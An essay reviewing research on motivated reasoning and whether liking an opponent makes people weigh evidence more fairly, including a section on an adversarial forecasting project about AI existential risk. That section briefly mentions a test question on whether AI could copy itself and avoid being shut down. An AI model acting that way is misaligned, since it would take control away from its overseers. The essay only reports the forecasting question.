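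Experiments that vary the advocate have the same weakness as experiments that use party cues. In the HPV vaccine study, for instance, swapping the experts' sides would have narrowed the gap whether readers became less defensive, reasonably trusted an expert who shared their values, or gave him more credit than he deserved.

People might resist evidence even without motivated reasoning. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people fit their assessment of facts to what they already believe. A likeable advocate might remove the coffee drinker's wish to defend her habit, but she would still start out believing that coffee is harmless, and she might count that belief a second time when judging new evidence.

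### Whether unequal scrutiny is unfair

People look harder for flaws in evidence they disagree with, but Kelly argues that this extra scrutiny isn't always bias. He imagines Socrates offering an argument for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who doesn't believe in it. In one version, Cebes dogmatically rejects the argument merely because he thinks its conclusion is false. In another, his disbelief makes him examine the argument so closely that he finds a subtle equivocation, which he would have missed if he had been neutral. The equivocation is a real flaw, and it counts just as much as if a believer had found it.

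The same goes for alternative explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. Someone who believes in deterrence will probably accept that explanation straight away, while a sceptic will look for another one. If the sceptic finds a plausible one, such as a difference in how well the two states police their cities, the figures really do give her less reason to believe in deterrence. Kelly compares this to how scientists put more effort into explaining results that don't fit a theory than results that do.

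Kelly doesn't think this excuses people entirely. Someone who has spent years finding the flaws in one side's evidence and overlooking those in the other's has a lopsided set of considerations, even if each one is correct. She may be blameless as long as she doesn't know how she came by it. Kelly compares her to someone whose only informant about a man called Leopold passes on everything discreditable and withholds the rest. It is reasonable for her to think badly of Leopold until she finds out what the informant has been doing. Likewise, Kelly thinks that once people learn about this habit of mind, they should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured.

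On this view, the coffee drinker's mistake is that she doesn't scrutinise the evidence in favour of coffee closely enough. A likeable friend might make things worse if the drinker responds by relaxing her scrutiny of the evidence against it too, since she would then treat the two sides equally but carelessly.

Hutmacher and colleagues cite research in which highly prejudiced people paid close attention to information that contradicted their stereotypes because they wanted to explain it away. So an experimenter can't use the time people spend on a likeable opponent's case to measure how fairly they judge it.

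### Whether it can be right not to move at all

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that a person can sometimes know an argument is misleading even if every step seems convincing and she can't find the flaw. In that case, he says, she should be closed-minded about the argument, meaning that it shouldn't make her less confident in her view. Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries, for example, were justified in rejecting his arguments that motion is impossible, although they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to say what was wrong.

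Likelihood ratios help explain why this can be reasonable. An apparently flawless argument is strong evidence only if false claims rarely have such arguments in their favour. On a technical subject, a skilled advocate may be able to argue either side almost equally smoothly, and a layperson won't be able to tell the difference. The likelihood ratio might then be only 1.5, so someone's confidence should fall from 99% to just 98.5%. She would look closed-minded to an observer even though she had moved by the right amount. Charm makes this problem worse if it helps bad arguments pass for good ones.

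This is easy to take too far. If the coffee drinker knows coffee is harmless, any evidence that it is harmful must be misleading, so it might seem that she can ignore all such evidence in advance. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox. C. S. Peirce described a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. The friend argued that Peirce already accepted free trade as the true doctrine and wouldn't want to believe something false.

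Kelly endorses a reply by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Before she sees the evidence, the coffee drinker may be justified in believing that coffee is harmless and that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. Once she has seen it, she may no longer be justified in believing that coffee is harmless, and then she has lost her reason for dismissing the evidence. Kelly adds that a dogmatist who consulted two equally reliable experts would side with whichever one she asked first, even if she went to him first because his office was closer.

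Harman's reply is compatible with Fantl's claim that people can sometimes still know something after hearing an argument against it that they can't answer, but it means the coffee drinker can't assume that she still knows. The bigger problem is that motivated reasoners also feel they know, so the people most likely to use Fantl's claim to justify keeping a belief are often those who don't know it to be true.

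She can guard against this by applying the same rule to her own side. If she dismisses a smooth argument against coffee because she isn't qualified to spot its flaws, she should also dismiss smooth arguments for it. Someone who finds this easy with Zeno's arguments may find it much harder with arguments about gun control.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by using evidence whose strength they know. If participants learn that a source is right three times out of four, a report from it has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the source is right only half the time, the ratio is 1. Little and Nunnari describe several experiments of this kind, in which people generally move in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but not by exactly the right amount.

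*The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses an especially clever version. Participants first answer a factual question with a figure that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message saying that the truth is above their figure, or that it is below, and judge whether the message is true. Little and Nunnari report that people still tended to trust messages that moved them towards what they wanted to believe. Their earlier beliefs can't explain this, since they had thought both messages equally likely to be true.

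An experiment to test the advice about likeable opponents would need to independently vary whether the speaker is likeable, how strong the argument is, and whether the conclusion is welcome. Participants would say how probable they thought a claim was before and after hearing the speaker, and earn more for accurate answers. They would also need to know that the researchers had assigned the arguments to the speakers at random. Otherwise they might reasonably treat a friendly manner as a sign of competence or honesty.

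The experiment needs both strong and weak arguments because, if liking a speaker opens the mind, it should help strong arguments more. It also needs welcome conclusions, even though the advice is about opponents, because a likeable opponent could bring people to the right answer either by removing their bias or by adding another that cancels it out. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to test a likeable speaker who supports something people already want to believe. The table gives the predictions for a worthless argument, heard by someone who starts at 80% and gives unwelcome arguments half their proper weight and welcome ones double.

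| Worthless argument | Neutral speaker | Likeable speaker, if liking removes the bias | Likeable speaker, if liking adds a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the person's view | 89% | 80% | 80% |
| For the person's view | 89% | 80% | 94% |

Both explanations predict 80% with an opponent, but their predictions differ widely with an ally. A defender of the advice could say that liking helps only when there is a threat to relieve, so a likeable ally would leave people at 89%. Even then, the ally shouldn't raise them to 94%.

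Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. They need about four times as many to detect a difference of the same size between the effect of liking an ally and the effect of liking an opponent, because each effect is itself a difference between groups, with its own margin of error.

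Existing studies use parts of this design. The experiments in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* vary the strength of the evidence about Barack Obama's health care law and check whether partisans who correct their factual beliefs keep or even harden their attitudes to the law and to Obama. *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's political beliefs after they receive new information with what an unbiased Bayesian would conclude. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian conclusion, which counts against the idea that clever people mostly use their intelligence to defend their own side. Neither these studies nor Greenwald's included a likeable advocate.

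The main drawback of using evidence of known strength is that it is unrealistic, as Little and Nunnari admit. People rarely meet a political argument labelled as right three times out of four. Researchers could make the test more realistic by having likeable and unlikeable speakers argue for many factual claims, half of them true and half false, and then checking whose listeners ended up closer to the truth. If likeable speakers only made people agree more, their listeners would become more accurate about the true claims and less accurate about the false ones.

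### Liking opponents more without agreeing with them

Warmer feelings or a change of opinion are poor evidence of fairer judgement, because these outcomes don't reliably change together. In Levy's (2021) Facebook experiment, reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, people who received news from the other side came to dislike the opposing party less, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

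According to a 2019 working-paper version, Levy recruited American Facebook users through advertisements on the site, and 37,492 of them completed the first survey and let him see which outlets they subscribed to. He randomly offered some of them four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half of those who got an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. After that, nobody told them to read anything, and Facebook's algorithm determined which posts they saw.

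About two months later, Levy asked people how warmly they felt towards each party. Among subscribers, the gap between their feelings for their own party and for the other was about 1 point out of 100 smaller for those offered outlets from the other side than for those offered outlets from their own. That is a small difference, although the same gap had grown by only 3.83 points between 1996 and 2016. The comparison doesn't show whether opposing news made people warmer or friendly news made them more hostile, because Levy was comparing these two groups with each other.

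Levy measured opinions on issues then in the news, such as Robert Mueller's investigation and the March for Our Lives movement against gun violence. The outlets' politics made very little difference to these opinions, and the sample was large enough to estimate this precisely.

He suggests that people learned the logic behind the other party's position without adopting its priorities. Suppose a Democrat reads that a regulation she supports has forced small firms to close. She still supports it because she cares much more about the pollution it prevents. But she can now see why someone who cares more about small firms would oppose it, and Republicans seem less unreasonable to her. If this is what happened, people learned something true, and their unchanged opinions should not be counted as a failure.

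Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues (2020) offer evidence for part of this explanation in *Exposure to opposing reasons reduces negative impressions of ideological opponents*. They found that people assume opponents are less likely than allies to have good reasons for their views. The more strongly people believed this, the more likely they were to say that their opponents lacked intelligence and moral character. Reading arguments for the opposing position improved their impression of the people who held it.

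Haidt claimed that liking people lets us take their ideas seriously. Stanley and colleagues found an effect in the other direction, in which people thought better of opponents after encountering their ideas. This makes it even harder to interpret studies in which people who feel close to a speaker also agree with the speaker more. By contrast, readers in the study by Balietti and colleagues felt less close to a writer after reading an opposing essay. Those readers had just seen a list of things they shared with the writer, so they may have expected to get along, whereas people who expect their opponents to have no good reasons can be pleasantly surprised.

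*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of what makes people less hostile to political opponents. The researchers invited academics and activists to suggest ways of improving partisans' attitudes, received 252 ideas, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three reduced hostility to the other party, by as much as 10.5 points out of 100. Showing people sympathetic individuals with different political beliefs and stressing an identity that both sides shared were among the most effective approaches.

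So a likeable opponent can make people considerably less hostile, at least right after the encounter. Other attitudes were harder to shift, with only six treatments reducing support for undemocratic practices and five reducing support for political violence. Different approaches worked best on these attitudes, such as correcting people's mistaken ideas about what the other side believes. A treatment that asked people to describe a likeable member of the other party came eleventh out of 25 at reducing hostility and last at reducing support for undemocratic practices.

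Voelkel and colleagues also measured "biased evaluation of politicized facts", which is closer to motivated reasoning. Several treatments reduced this bias, and those that reduced hostility tended to reduce it too. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for Galef's advice, because it links warmer feelings towards opponents with fairer treatment of facts.

But the connection is between treatments, so it doesn't show that the warmer feelings caused the improvement. A treatment that corrects a false belief about the other party could make people less hostile and also change their judgements of related facts, without either change causing the other. The measure of bias would also need to separate what people want to be true from what they already believe, or it would have the problem that Tappin and colleagues describe. And the treatments were meant to improve people's attitudes to opponents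 and to democracy, whereas someone who follows Galef's advice meets a likeable person who is also trying to change her mind, possibly with a bad argument.

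## What happens when people choose the advocate themselves

Most participants in experiments on hearing the other side heard it because a researcher had arranged it, and often paid them to pay attention. People who take Galef's advice have to find an advocate in their own time and can stop listening whenever they like. A likeable advocate might therefore help most by getting them to listen at all. But because they choose the advocate themselves, they may pick someone who won't challenge their views much.

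### Why people avoid the other side

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies that let people choose between information supporting their views or behaviour and information challenging them. People moderately preferred the supporting information. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* (Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, 2017) gives the average effect as d = 0.36, and as 0.46 for political issues.

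Frimer and his co-authors tested whether people would give up money to avoid their opponents' arguments. In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not ban same-sex marriage, they asked 202 Americans whether they supported it. Participants could read eight statements against their own view and enter a draw for $10, or read eight statements supporting it and enter a draw for $7. Of these participants, 63% chose the smaller prize, with almost no difference between supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage. In a second sample of 245 people, 62% did.

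This shows less aversion than it seems to, because avoiding the other side cost people little. The researchers didn't tell people their odds of winning, but if one person in 200 won, taking the smaller prize cost about a cent and a half on average. Participants also had no neutral topic to choose, so some may have picked their own side because they enjoyed hearing from it, not to avoid the other. A later study by Frimer and colleagues, conducted before Canada's 2015 election, used undecided voters as a rough comparison. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats and of the Conservatives were both keener than undecided voters to hear from their own side, but only New Democrat supporters were less keen to hear from the other.

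Much of the avoidance looks more like indifference than dread. When asked about the upcoming 2016 election, American partisans were about as interested in hearing from the other side's voters as in taking out the trash, and they much preferred either to having a tooth pulled. On gun control, both sides were close to neutral about hearing from opponents. People even preferred to hear from those who shared their taste in colas or airplane seats, though they presumably felt little need to defend those tastes.

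The researchers asked another 236 people how interested they were in hearing from either a supporter or an opponent of same-sex marriage, chosen at random. People were less interested when the speaker disagreed with them, apparently in part because they expected anger, effort, a fight or damage to their relationship with the speaker. Some of these fears are exaggerated. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies with 2,455 people. Hillary Clinton's voters expected to feel worse watching Donald Trump's inaugural address than they actually did. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the opposing party.

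The main reason was that people underestimated how much they would agree with what they heard. Correcting their expectations reduced their preference for their own side's material by 24% to 34%. People who can't find a likeable opponent may therefore still become less reluctant if they learn that the experience will be less unpleasant than they expect. The result is also a reason to look for an opponent who shares a premise, because the common ground is visible from the start.

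Another barrier is that people expect opponents not to listen to them. In *Attributions of Emotion and Reduced Attitude Openness Prevent People from Engaging Others*, Teeny and Petty (2022) found that people on both sides of an issue think their opponents' views rest more on emotion, and less on reasons, than their allies' views do. They infer that opponents won't hear them out, which makes them less willing to engage.

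### Whether a likeable advocate gets people to listen

None of these studies offered people a likeable opponent, but they suggest that one who admits uncertainty and argues in good faith, as Galef recommends, should seem less closed-minded than the opponents people imagine. Warmth alone may not be enough, because a good friend who gets upset whenever gun control comes up could seem as unwilling to listen as a stranger.

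Minson and Dorison reviewed three explanations for why people avoid opposing views: these views threaten their sense of themselves, thinking about them takes effort, and people suffer from naive realism, the illusion that they see the world objectively. They found the most evidence for naive realism, although they think the question needs more systematic research. If I believe I see the facts as they are, I will assume that anyone who disagrees is ignorant or unreasonable and that listening to them is a waste of time. An advocate who is obviously well informed and reasonable would be hard to dismiss in this way, whether or not I liked her.

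Still, the best reason for the advice may be that it gets people to listen. Suppose an argument moves everyone who reads it by 4 points on a 100-point scale, whoever wrote it. If 40% of people would read it from a stranger and 80% would read it from an author they like, the average shift is 1.6 points with the stranger and 3.2 with the likeable author. An experiment that made everyone read it would show no benefit from likeability. So the weak results for friendly chatbots and well-matched strangers don't rule out a large benefit in ordinary life.

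The benefit could be even larger if liking an advocate kept people reading for months, since most of the Fox News viewers stopped watching CNN once the payments ended. But readers in the study by Balietti and colleagues felt less close to a writer after just one opposing essay.

Arguing with a friend also risks damaging the relationship, which is one of the barriers that Frimer's participants described. That risk might lead someone to change the subject just as the conversation becomes useful. There is no such risk with a writer or podcaster, which may be why Galef's suggestion of following a congenial writer or media outlet is easier to keep up than a series of arguments with a friend.

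### Choosing to listen to someone unlikeable

Older research suggests that when people choose to listen, an unlikeable speaker may persuade them more than a likeable one. The explanation comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. As *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* describes it, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and they try to restore consistency. The paper gives the example of someone who strongly dislikes the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. The pleasure of the dinner fits with eating the chops, which makes the conflict easier to bear.

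*Motivated explanation*, a review of research on how people's wishes shape their explanations, adds that people resolve the conflict only if they trace their discomfort to something they freely chose to do. A hunter might agree to hear a campaigner argue for a gun-storage law he opposes. If she is charming, he can tell himself that he listened because he enjoyed her company. If she is unpleasant, he needs another reason, and an obvious one is that her argument was worth hearing. He should therefore move further towards her view when she is unpleasant. If someone had forced him to listen, he would have nothing to justify, so her unpleasantness would not make her more persuasive.

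Jones and Brehm (1967) and Himmelfarb and Arazi (1974) studied choice and the speaker's attractiveness together, and are usually cited for the claim that freely choosing to hear an unattractive speaker can increase persuasion. *On the effectiveness of deviant- and conventional-appearing communicators* (1974) tested the idea in a field experiment. A campaigner visited 120 householders at home and gave them all the same message about sales tax and income tax, which went against their views. The campaigner dressed conventionally for some visits and looked like a social deviant for others. In follow-up interviews, householders who had heard the deviant-looking campaigner had changed their attitudes more.

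*Eating Fried Grasshoppers* summarises an experiment in which Philip Zimbardo had people try to persuade others to eat the insects. About half the participants ate at least one, whether the person asking was pleasant or unpleasant. But those asked by the unpleasant person came to think better of grasshoppers as food, especially if they hadn't been offered money.

I would not put much weight on these results. The tax experiment compared two styles of dress but did not compare people who chose to listen with people who had to. If open-minded householders were more willing to listen to a strange-looking visitor, his audience would have been easier to persuade for that reason alone. Eating a grasshopper is also a much bigger commitment than listening to an argument.

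Many psychology findings from before the past decade or so have failed to replicate, and dissonance research has had trouble replicating the effect of free choice. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a joint replication by 39 laboratories, in which nearly 5,000 participants took part and people wrote essays against their own views. Those who wrote such an essay changed their attitudes compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference.

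Chaiken's finding that a likeable administrator was more persuasive doesn't contradict the dissonance account, because her students did not choose whom to read. Experiments with assigned speakers may exaggerate how much likeability would help people who choose for themselves. But this isn't a good reason to seek out rude opponents, since the hunter acquires another bias if he decides an argument is good because he needs to justify having listened to it.

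### The opponent who disagrees least

People who choose their own opponents can also choose ones who are easy to resist. *The Sequential Exposure Bias* (Hepler, 2014) cites research in which people preferred opposing information when they expected it to be weak, because refuting it made them more confident they were right. For example, a liberal might hear the other side by watching the silliest clips from Fox News.

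People tend to like those who agree with them, so someone who chooses a likeable opponent may choose one who disagrees with her relatively little. An opponent of abortion, for example, may pick a congenial advocate for abortion rights who shares most of her misgivings and wants slightly looser limits. She may then hear mostly arguments for a different time limit and still believe she has considered the case for abortion rights.

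An opponent who disagrees strongly on one question may still share the assumptions that most need testing. The libertarian investor in Galef's story challenged Jerry Taylor's view of climate change, but he was in no position to challenge Taylor's libertarianism because he shared it. People listen more readily to an argument built on premises they share, but such an argument doesn't test those premises.

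Rough numbers can illustrate this loss. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in her view and plans to see whether an opponent can produce an argument she can't answer. A formidable opponent would produce one 70% of the time if she were wrong and 20% of the time if she were right. A mild opponent who shares most of her assumptions would produce one 20% of the time if she were wrong and 10% of the time if she were right. Bayes' rule then gives her new confidence.

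| Opponent | She can answer everything | She meets an argument she can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 82% | 67% |
| Formidable | 91% | 53% |

She learns less from the mild opponent whatever happens. The main risk is in the left-hand column, where she might leave a comfortable conversation 91% confident when only 82% is justified. A mild opponent is still better than none, so the mild one is the better choice if she would never sit through an hour with the formidable one.

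In several experiments, Hepler found that people who were going to read both sides tended to start with their own, and that this made the other side's case less persuasive when they reached it. The topics ranged from unfamiliar consumer products to civil rights. This tendency was stronger when people strongly wanted to defend their view. So a reader who gives both sides equal time can still favour her own by reading it first.

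### Eight weeks of civil disagreement about AI

If choosing good opponents and listening to them patiently brings people closer together, we should see the effect among informed people who do it for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration on a question about artificial intelligence, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

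The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The organisers looked for well-informed, collaborative people on both sides.

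The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants made forecasts, argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in the few times discussion turned combative. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

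| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Hardly any of this movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error, but their average forecast moved slightly away from the concerned group's.

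The concerned group also looks more flexible than it was, because its forecasts had more room to fall. Its median fell from 25% to 20%, which cuts the odds by a quarter, while the other group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which raises the odds by a fifth. The two shifts would take fairly similar amounts of evidence to justify.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for why the groups converged so little. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the groups misunderstood each other. When asked at the end for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Both knew, for instance, that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and that concerned participants thought nobody knew how to give an advanced AI safe goals. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they were satisfied with the other group and four said they were dissatisfied,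 although some still felt misunderstood.

Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap between the groups either. Participants searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics could not expect to move far, because someone's present confidence has to equal the average of what she expects it to be later. A person who says 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

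The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450.

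Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook largely unrelated to AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Even a politely made argument about AI gives people little reason to change how they weigh theory against precedent.

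The project couldn't isolate the effect of likeability because it had no comparison group of ruder opponents. Nobody can yet check which forecasts were right, so the lack of movement doesn't prove that anyone was biased, though Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible explanation. The project is still evidence against the hope that enough time with a civil and capable opponent will usually settle a deep disagreement.

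One finding is more favourable to Galef. Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence than because they would want to fit in. If so, a sceptic might learn more from a fellow sceptic who had become worried than from 80 hours with people who had always been worried.

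Scientists who run experiments with their rivals report something similar. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories but often came to a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." These scholars were able to collect new data on the question that divided them, which is impossible with a catastrophe in 2100. Nearly all of them had also finished their projects, and people who fell out with their opponents halfway through might have answered differently.

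### A procedure for readers

The evidence suggests a way to follow Galef's advice that partly protects against its weaknesses. This is an inference from separate findings, and none of these studies tested the whole routine.

A reader should start by writing down how confident she is in her view, as a percentage. The capital punishment experiments showed that people are poor at reporting how their opinions have changed, so she can't rely on remembering what she used to think.

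Next, she should choose two advocates, one likeable enough that she will keep listening and one formidable. Ideally, she should ask people on the other side to name the formidable one, because they know which of their arguments are strongest and have no reason to go easy on her. She doesn't have to like this advocate, though she can reasonably rule out anyone abusive. Hearing both advocates before going back to her own side's replies would also help.

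As she listens, she should rate each argument before deciding what she now thinks about the question. If an argument depends on a study, she can judge the methods before looking at the result. If she keeps rating the likeable advocate's arguments higher, she can check whether they would still deserve those ratings if the other advocate had made them. She should write down a new percentage only after these steps.

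A few weeks later, she should write down her confidence again, along with the reasons she can remember, before looking at her notes. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people's distrust of a source faded with time, so an argument she dismissed because of who made it may now look better. A view she adopted because she liked someone may also have faded, as happened with some of Chaiken's students. If she still holds the new view but can remember only how pleasant the advocate was, she should reread the arguments.
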